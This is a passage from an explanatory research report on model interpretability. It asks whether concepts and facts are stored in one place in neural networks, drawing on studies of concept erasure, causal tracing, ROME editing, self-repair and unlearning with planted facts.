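# Is a concept localized if erasing it damages related concepts or leaves it recoverable?

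## What it means to say that a model keeps a concept in one place

In research on neural networks, localization is the claim that one particular part of a network holds a particular fact, object or skill. Researchers usually support the claim by changing that part and observing that the model's behaviour changes. This matters because developers would like to delete things such as a stranger's phone number or an artist's style from a finished model without paying to retrain it. Deletion would be much easier if each of these were stored in one place.

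*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) applied thirteen methods for making Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public model that turns written descriptions into pictures, unable to draw a chosen object. When the object was "horse", a method called ESD stopped the model from drawing most horses when the prompt named one, but the model could still draw a horse when the prompt described a jockey without using the word "horse". A more aggressive method, STEREO, prevented most of the horses from such indirect prompts but ruined the model's pictures of donkeys. A third, SalUn, badly damaged the pictures of related animals, and horses still appeared in more than a quarter of the pictures from indirect prompts.

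In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that one can identify across different contexts. In this example, horse is the target concept, which the intervention should remove, and donkey is a neighbour, a distinct but related concept that should survive. The harm to donkeys is collateral damage, and the horse under the jockey is a case of recovery. Both failures seem to count against the idea that the model kept the horse concept in one place from which it could be removed, but how strongly they do so depends on what "in one place" means.

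### Weights, activations and the parts of a model

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Training sets the weights, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the values the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and each input produces new ones. Asking where a model keeps a concept, such as "horse", can therefore be a question about its weights or its activations, and the two answers may differ.

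Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer). Each block reads the stream and adds its result back in. Leaving out some normalisation, Barez and colleagues write the stream after one layer as

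new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output,

so that the stream at any depth is the original input plus everything the blocks have added so far. Attention mostly moves information between positions, for example from "Paris" to the end of "Paris is located in", and it does so through several heads working in parallel. The MLP works on each position separately. Because the contributions add up, two blocks far apart can push toward the same answer, and a late block can use what a much earlier one wrote.

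Much of the talk about stored facts comes from one way of reading the MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that, bias terms aside, its formula is

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … ,

where x is the input at one position, the k's and v's are rows of two weight matrices, and f is a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each key k measures how well the input fits some pattern. Its value v is a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream in proportion to the fit. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs in each layer, collected the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in a range of times, another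 to passages about television shows.

This reading is appealing because it gives a fact a single location. If a key detects "Paris is located in" and its value promotes "France", rewriting one vector would change the fact. The same paper also gives reasons for caution. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, which means hundreds of them, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single pair. The evidence was weaker for values than for keys. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed the snippet that most strongly activated its key at most about 3.5% of the time, and in the lower layers almost never. The upper-layer rate is far above chance (0.0004%) but far too low for a reliable lookup table. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)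 still offers "knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of these layers.

When Stable Diffusion is trained, an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the training procedure adds random noise, and a network called a U-Net learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step (fifty steps in the horse experiments), and a decoder turns the result into an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which cross-attention layers feed into the U-Net at every step. Several erasure methods change these layers, where the word "horse" would seem to put a horse in the picture. But Wang and colleagues note that the text encoders often treat a prompt as little more than a bag of words, so "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can together produce activations much like those "horse" produces.

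Two tools, fine-tuning and probes, come up often. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many erasure methods are forms of fine-tuning, and so are many attempts to bring an erased concept back. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from one spot in the model, to test whether those activations are enough to distinguish, say, prompts about horses from prompts about cars. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present there, but it does not show that the model uses the information, as Barez and colleagues stress. A complex enough probe can also score well by picking up something merely correlated with the concept, or even noise. Researchers commonly check for this by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

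### Editing, unlearning and erasure

Three kinds of intervention target a concept inside a trained model. Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another, so that the model should complete "Paris is located in" with, for instance, "Italy". Unlearning removes knowledge from a language model without putting a particular answer in its place. Concept erasure removes a concept from an image model, or from a representation (the activations at some point in a network). The field often uses these terms more loosely. Barez and colleagues, for example, classify a method that rewrites a language model's MLP weights as concept erasure. The distinction still matters for judging success, because an edit can be checked by looking for the new answer. Unlearning has to be checked by showing that the knowledge is gone, and a model may still contain an answer it has stopped giving.

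All three need at least two tests, one for what should change and one for what should not. For unlearning, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes a forget set, which pairs prompts with the outputs the model should lose, and a retain set of prompts whose outputs should stay much the same. The model should also lose those outputs when the forget prompts are reworded, and unlearning should take less compute than training a new model on cleaned data.

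For knowledge editing, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use three scores. The rewrite score is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest gain possible:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

If an edit raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.90, the edit scores about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is calculated for a similar subject, such as Marseille, for which the old answer is still right. It is 1 if the probability of "Italy" for that subject has not changed, and 0 if it has changed as much as it could.

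Wang and colleagues sort their image prompts into four types. Direct prompts name the target. Indirect prompts use words that often appear with the target in image captions but never name it. Neighbour prompts name related concepts, and control prompts name unrelated ones, such as a cactus, which helps to distinguish damage to related concepts from a general decline. Choosing the neighbours takes some judgement, because the list for horse includes mare, foal and stallion as well as donkey and zebra, and it is unclear whether a model with no concept of a horse should produce good images of a stallion.

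### Two arguments from failed erasures

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the usual way to argue that a behaviour is localized. Researchers find a candidate location with some heuristic, run the model to collect its activations, and edit the activations at that location. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count the change as evidence that the location is responsible. Wang and Veitch then give a case where this inference misleads. Editing 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to chosen heads, but the best edits to 16 randomly picked heads often worked just as well.

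Failure may prove more than success, which proves little. The horse experiment suggests two arguments that something was wrong with the claim of localization, and the first starts from the damage.

1. If a model keeps a concept in one place, then erasing the concept there leaves other concepts intact.
2. Erasing the concept does not leave other concepts intact.
3. Therefore the model does not keep the concept in one place.

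The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true. Common practice in the field supports premise 1. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) observes that knowledge editing assumes a behaviour sits in a small part of the weights, and that an edit counts as successful only if it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Wang and colleagues find a similar assumption in image work, where methods treat concepts as "localized and independently suppressible". But being localized and being independently suppressible are different properties, and premise 1 holds only if the first implies the second. Two phone numbers on one slip of paper are both in one place, but burning the slip to destroy one also destroys the other.

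Premise 2 bears on the claim only if the erasure affected nothing outside the place where the concept is supposedly kept. A method that also changes weights elsewhere can damage the concept of a donkey even if the model keeps the concept of a horse in one place. The damaged concepts must also be ones that should have survived, which is doubtful for "stallion", since a stallion is a male horse.

The second argument starts from recovery.

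1. If an edit had erased a concept at the place where the model kept it, the concept could not return unless the model learned it again from nothing.
2. The concept does return, through prompts that avoid its name or after a little more training.
3. Therefore the edit did not erase the concept at the place where the model kept it.
4. Therefore the researchers chose the wrong place, or there is no such place.

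There is plenty of evidence that erased concepts come back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique for teaching an image generator a new subject, effectively restores erased concepts, and concludes that erasure methods typically suppress a concept without eliminating it. Boglioni and colleagues conclude the same about language models, describing knowledge that later resurfaces as merely "obfuscated".

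The step from 3 to 4 is the weak point. An edit can change the right weights but remove only part of the concept. It can also leave the information intact and break the read-out, the later machinery that turns information in the activations into an answer. In both cases, the concept could return even if the model had kept it in one place. The second premise also needs a standard of comparison. Further training can teach horses to a model that has never seen one, so a return counts against the edit only if the edited model relearns the concept sooner, or from fewer examples, than such a model would learn it. Indirect prompts avoid this problem because they involve no training, but they have a smaller one. A model with no trace of horses left might still put some large animal under a jockey, and the classifier that scored these pictures had to choose one of 65 labels, so it could have labeled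 that animal a horse.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) reports a tension between keeping side effects small and withstanding prompts designed to bring the concept back. A narrow edit may leave the concept recoverable, and a broad one may damage related concepts. Someone who takes either result as evidence against localization can end up calling a concept unlocalized whichever way the edit goes wrong, without having said what would count as localization.

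### Five meanings of "in one place"

"The model keeps the concept here" can mean at least five things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

- *Carried.* The concept is present in the activations at some place while the model processes an input. Probes bear on this, and so does activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. Causal tracing, the method behind many claims about where facts sit, is a version of it.
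- *Editable.* Altering the weights at a place changes what the model does with the concept, whether or not those weights held it before. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), on removing people's identities from models that handle both images and text, separates involvement in a behaviour from "editable storage" because the components that matter most in tracing need not be the best ones to edit.
- *Stored.* Particular weights hold the concept, so that the model would lack it without what those weights learned. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats activation experiments as evidence about the flow of information and keeps claims about its source for experiments on weights. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) draws a similar line between the information that passes through a model and the mechanisms that act on it. Storage is hard to verify in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking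 one localization method against another shows only that the two agree, since nobody has an independent record of where training put the fact.
- *Separable.* The target shares little enough with its neighbours that one can take it out and leave them whole. The opposite is entanglement, the degree to which the target and other concepts share representations or weights. A concept could be stored in a very small set of weights and still be badly entangled.
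- *Removed.* This describes the model after an intervention: the information is gone, and the model behaves like one that never learned the concept. The contrast is with suppression, where the concept no longer appears in outputs but the information behind it remains. For image generators, Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that make the target less likely to appear from methods that interfere with the model's internal guidance. Under either description the horses can vanish from the pictures, so the pictures from direct prompts cannot settle whether the model has lost the concept or only the usual way of reaching it.

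## Where a fact is carried and where it can be changed

For some time, researchers used causal tracing to decide both where a language model carries a fact and where to change it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing together with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by altering one matrix in one layer. ROME works well, but the strength of a fact's trace at a layer barely predicts how well ROME will edit that fact there.

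### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and the researcher saves every activation. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. This hides the subject from the model, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
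3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as normal.

The tracing effect is the amount by which the right answer comes back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − p(Seattle | noise).

Hase and colleagues divide this increase by the whole drop, here 0.923 − 0.001, so 0 means no recovery and 1 full recovery. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.47, the fractional effect would be about 0.51. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information about Seattle is available.

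The map is less precise than it looks. Restoring one layer's MLP output usually has too little effect to bring the answer back, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example, five in most of Hase and colleagues' analysis). The number of layers restored also affects where the peak appears. With ten layers, facts that would otherwise peak in layers 1 to 4 tend to peak at layer 5.

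Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

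From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers add stored information about a subject at the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

A large tracing effect shows that the information has reached a point in the model and that later layers can use it, but it doesn't show which weights supplied it.

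### The ROME edit

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. The key k is the whole list of the block's inner activations at one token, and the output is v = Wk. (Geva and colleagues gave each inner unit a key of its own; here one key describes a subject.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value:

- The key, k\*, is the average of the inner activations at the last token of "Space Needle", with various short random texts in front of the name.
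- The new value, v\*, comes from an optimisation. It is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token, while leaving the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" much as it was.

ROME then changes W so that the key produces the new value, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

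C records how keys usually vary, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The update has rank one, meaning that it can push the block's output along only one direction, v\* − Wk\*. The input determines how far. For any other input, with key k,

change in output = p · (v\* − Wk\*), where p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives this coefficient p as a measure of interference between facts. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has no overlap with the edited key when the overlap is weighted using C.

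Real keys have thousands of entries, but a two-entry example shows how the spillover works. Suppose the first entry is large for nearly every landmark, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the Space Needle's key be (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1), and the denominator of p is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Another Seattle landmark with the key (2, 0.2) has a numerator of 1.2, so p is 0.6 and its output moves 60% as far as the Space Needle's. A landmark with the key (2, −1) has a numerator of 0, so its output does not move. Without C, p would have been 0.84 for the first of these landmarks and 0.6 for the second. The weighting discounts what most landmarks have in common, but a neighbour whose key is similar in other ways still moves. Whether a 60% shift changes the neighbour's answer depends on how strongly the model favoured "Seattle" before the edit.

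On CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts that Meng and colleagues built, edited copies of GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, the models still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. On average it worked best at the last token of the subject, and it generalised best at layer 18, near the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts. But the update doesn't require W to have held the fact beforehand. The formula uses the layer's present output for the key and the output the editor wants instead, so it could write "Paris" into a layer that had no role in producing "Seattle".

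### Hase and colleagues' test

Two averages can peak in the same region even if tracing is useless for any particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly, traced each one, and then used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, one at a time. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, then a fact with a strong trace at some layer should be easier to edit there.

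A larger tracing effect did not predict a higher rewrite score. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing may have added only 0.1 points because rewrite scores varied little within each layer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The paraphrase score varied more, so it is a better test. The layer explained only 27.9% of its variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 points. The finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero.

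A defender of tracing could object that writing a new fact is a different task from altering the old one. Hase and colleagues tested four other tasks, each with four methods: ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the update over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The ranges below cover the four methods.

| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance in rewrite score explained by layer | Added by tracing |
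|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Produce a chosen false answer | 68–95% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 7–75% | 0–1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 64–93% | 0–0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 38–91% | 0–1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Produce the right answer even when noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 0.3–3.2 points |

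Of these edits, Fact Erasure is the closest to deleting a concept, and knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most there. But tracing added almost nothing to predictions of how well the edit worked. Even a successful erasure would show only suppression, because the score measures how far the right answer's probability fell. Tracing helped slightly with Fact Forcing when the edit used fine-tuning, adding about 3 points. Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and has the same goal, so tracing helped mainly when the edit was designed to resemble it. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

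Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights best alters what the model does with that fact. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average. They also warn against generalizing too far from the result. They tested two models, both old and small by current standards, on short English prompts with simple factual answers, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

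### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest why ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough addition to the residual stream from one layer might override what five or ten others contributed. Their hypothesis is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers.

Hase and colleagues had a doubt about this, however. If many layers could do the same job, one might expect to be able to swap them, but they say that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a transformer. Meng and colleagues rely on the opposite claim, that the order of layers can change with little effect, although both papers cite the same 2021 study of an older model, BERT.

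Later results fall somewhere in between. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Medium kept 96.6% of its benchmark accuracy without layer 5 but only 62.5% without layer 0. The newer Qwen3-8B kept 91.7% on average after one well-chosen layer was removed, but 74.9% on a test that requires the exact last word of a passage, which is closer to recalling a fact than answering a multiple-choice question is. Some layers are therefore nearly interchangeable for some purposes, which weakens the doubt but doesn't remove it.

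An edit may work without interchangeable layers, as long as it is made at a layer that can detect the subject and write something that later layers will use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a layer can meet both conditions without helping to recall the fact. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block has 3,072 inner activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the inner directions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the output. Activity along some of these directions still differs between subjects, because the block reads a residual stream that contains the subject. Other directions are dormant, meaning that activity along them could change the answer but normally stays the same whatever the subject is. An intervention along a mixture of the two uses the disconnected part to tell subjects apart and the dormant part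 to change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found mixtures like this that switched a model's answer from one fact to another, although replacing the block's entire inner activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL were nearly equivalent to interventions of this kind. When they removed the disconnected part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. Those layers lie above the tracing peak, so the result explains ROME's success far from the peak better than what happens at the peak. It still shows that a successful edit at a location doesn't imply that the fact was stored there.

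### Newer models

The early MLP site that Meng and colleagues found also appears in several newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, and *Moir* (2026) reports a peak at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports the site in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

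Tracing is a less consistent guide to where to edit. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through the two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared edit success with trace strength. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits continued to succeed at layers well past those with strong traces. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing on Dream, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the low correlation. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was calculated from averages over many facts, the same kind of comparison Meng and colleagues had made.

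Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer to find its best layer, then compared the results with those from one fixed layer for all the facts. On CounterFact with LLaMA2-7B, the fixed layer reached a rewrite accuracy of 99.95%, against 100% for the individually chosen layers. The gap was wider on a set of biographies with Gemma3-12B (85.4% against 93.0%), but there the layer that tracing selected reached only 68.2%. If each fact had to be edited at its own layer, a single layer for all of them should do badly, and mostly it doesn't. Tracing still beat picking layers at random in these experiments.

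The choice of layers hardly affected how often edits succeeded in Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 94.8% for edits in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input.

The layer that tracing identifies can also change when the fact stays the same. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording a prompt doesn't change the weights, but a shift between layers is what one would expect from a method that finds where a fact is carried during a particular run. Three prompts about one fact are weak evidence,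 though, and the traces did tend to fall in a similar region of the model.

### Necessary, sufficient and unique places

A place in the model is necessary for an answer if the model loses the answer without it. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the answer back, and unique if no other place is sufficient. People who say a fact is "in layer 6" usually mean something close to uniqueness, which neither a strong tracing result nor a successful edit can establish.

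*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses a small imaginary circuit to show how these properties can occur separately. Two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which produces the answer.

- If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted. Corrupting either one in a clean run destroys the answer.
- If C needs only one of them, restoring either brings the answer back, while corrupting either does nothing, because the other still works.

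Causal tracing tests components by restoring them, so it can miss components that work only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that an automated search that restores components one after another may find only one of two components that depend on each other, or neither. Deletion can instead miss components that are each enough on their own. If a model holds a fact in two such places, erasing one will seem to have no effect, even though the fact was held there.

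Wang and Veitch's experiment with 16 random attention heads left open the possibility that editing that many heads allows too much freedom. To test uniqueness, they drew 24 heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. Five of the 24 made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning without the single-head restriction did, and none of the five had scored well on the probes meant to find truthfulness. If Wang and Veitch had tried only one of those five heads, the result would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness was located there.

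### Self-repair

Ablation, which means deleting a component to test whether it is necessary, can also mislead because later parts of a language model sometimes make up for the loss in the same run, without any training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how models recall facts and found that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with losses.

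Self-repair is possible because an ablation changes what later components read. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies this in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy the right name into the answer to sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". When those heads are ablated, later heads change their outputs in favour of the right name. Two of these later heads, which account for 39% of the repair, normally suppress copied names and do so less when there is less copying. At least this part of the repair does not depend on a spare copy of the information.

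The size of the repair is how much a component directly adds to the right answer's score, minus how much that score falls when the component is deleted. If a head adds 2 points and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, and finds repair for many heads in the later layers, though it is rarely complete. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that even deleting a whole layer barely worsened a model's predictions, for any layer except the first.

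A small loss after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component did not contribute to the answer. For the same reason, a fact may survive a deletion because later layers adjusted, not because the erasure failed to remove it. Deleting several suspected components together helps resolve this ambiguity, as does measuring each one's direct contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends claiming to have found the mechanism only if restoring the components brings the behaviour back, ablating them destroys it, and both results hold on examples not used in the search. Even then, the results would identify only the components at work while the model answers. To find out whether particular weights store the fact, researchers need a model in which they put the fact in those weights themselves.

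## Where a fact is stored: experiments that fix the place in advance

Suppose two localization methods both pick layer 6 as the place where a model stores which city the Space Needle is in. Both may be detecting something other than storage, such as how active the layer is whenever a landmark is mentioned. A third method with the same bias would also pick layer 6. Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to check methods against each other in this way.

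Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the place before the model learns the fact. They select some weights and let only those change when the model trains on something it has never seen, such as an invented person's email address. They can then test whether a localization method finds the selected weights. In a second test, called oracle localization, they give an erasure method the true location and check whether erasing there works better than erasing somewhere else.

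### Finding a planted sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran the first test in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, too recently for their models to have read about them. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% of the MLP value vectors (the v's in Geva and colleagues' formula) at random across all layers, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used each of five localization methods to select 0.1% of the vectors in every layer as candidates for where the sentence was stored.

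Localization methods do find planted vectors, though some find many more than others. Random guessing would find 0.1% of them. A method called Hard Concrete learns a switch for each vector, nearly always fully on or fully off. The switches are trained to keep the sentence intact with as few on as possible. This method found 46% to 56% of the planted vectors, depending on the model, and 68% to 94% when it could nominate five times as many. The weakest method, which ranks vectors by how strongly the model activates them, found 8% to 34%.

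These figures may be too low. Chang and colleagues point out that some of the vectors they trained may not help the model remember the sentence, but failing to find one of those still counts as a miss. When they planted each sentence in 1% of the vectors instead of 0.1%, Hard Concrete found a smaller share of them (30% to 50%), perhaps because each vector held less of the information.

They also tested the same methods on text that the models had memorized during ordinary pretraining. The true location of this text was unknown, so they switched off the vectors each method selected and measured how far accuracy fell on the memorized passages. They preferred this to editing because, as Hase and colleagues had found, an edit that writes new values may succeed even in the wrong place, and switching a vector off leaves much less freedom to do this. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of vectors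 that Hard Concrete selected lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages.

In GPT-2 XL, removing one passage sometimes damaged recall of related ones. Removing one mailing address harmed recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not say whether the method had failed to separate related passages or the model used the same vectors for all of them. The planted sentences couldn't settle this, because each copy of the model had received only one. Still, the two tests ranked the five methods in broadly the same order, which is some reason to think that planting resembles ordinary memorization in some respects.

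### Erasing in the right place and in the wrong one

Finding the right weights is useful for deletion only if erasing there works better than erasing elsewhere. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B with TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. The forget set was a tenth of the collection.

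Comparing erasers is awkward because nearly any of them can forget more by damaging more. Lee and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves. They measured how much of an answer a model still knows by its extraction strength:

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens supplied / tokens in the answer),

where "tokens supplied" is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest correctly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the strength is 0.75. A good eraser lowers this on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. To get a range of milder and stronger erasures from one run, they averaged the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each mixture, and took the area under the curve. A second score recorded how well the model had forgotten at the point where its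 general usefulness had fallen to 95% of the original.

They first trained the models on the authors in the ordinary way, then used each of three existing localization methods to choose 10% of the value vectors for unlearning. Choosing 10% at random gave better results on both scores in both models. For OLMo2, the area was 0.582 with random vectors and 0.542 with the best of the three methods; for LLaMA, the difference was smaller, 0.529 against 0.525. This comparison included the activation-based method that had come last in Chang and colleagues' tests but left out Hard Concrete, so it is weak evidence about the best localizers available. In a follow-up with 5% of the vectors, a localizer called WAGLE did slightly better than random choice on the area and worse on the other score.

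The controlled experiment removed the localizer from the question.

1. Lee and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on the retain set alone. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning, a model that never met the authors in the forget set.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They then unlearned the forget set, either in the same 10% (Oracle) or in a different 10% chosen at random from the rest (Random).

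They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods. WGA lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, giving the most weight to the tokens the model assigns the highest probability. NPO lowers the answers' probability relative to the original model. DPO trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set toward a fixed random direction. The table gives the area under the curve, where higher is better.

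| Method | LLaMA, Random | LLaMA, Oracle | OLMo2, Random | OLMo2, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across both scores, Oracle did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, with p-values from 0.31 to 0.72. Five seeds might miss a small benefit but would probably have revealed a large one. Changing the method had a much larger effect than changing the place. In OLMo2, going from RMU to NPO raised the area by about 0.2, while going from Random to Oracle changed it by less than 0.01. A smaller replication on invented personal records, with three seeds and NPO only, also found no significant difference (p = 0.44).

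These four methods don't specify what the planted weights should become, so they may not make full use of knowing where those weights are. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a fifth method, which trained the model to match, at every layer, the MLP outputs of the ideal model from step 1. Changing the wrong 10% of the vectors still worked about as well as changing the right 10%.

This goes further than Hase and colleagues' result, which left open whether tracing had failed to find where the facts were stored. Here the experimenters knew where the model had stored the facts, and the erasers still worked as well elsewhere. On these measures, how well a fact can be edited at a place does not show whether it is stored there.

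But the Random erasures did not remove the facts in the sense this report uses, because they left the planted vectors unchanged. Those vectors are the only difference between the ideal model from step 1 and the model from step 2, which knows every author in the forget set, so copying them into the ideal model would rebuild the step 2 model. The Random erasures must therefore have worked by making other weights counteract the planted ones. This suppression scored as highly as changes to the planted weights, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether it would survive further training.

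### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, a testbed that limits in advance where a model can store particular facts. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They gave each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights in most of the model, and training on a profile could change only its group's weights. Ordinary text, mixed in throughout to preserve general ability, could change any weight. They did this with OLMo models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and assigned three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set.

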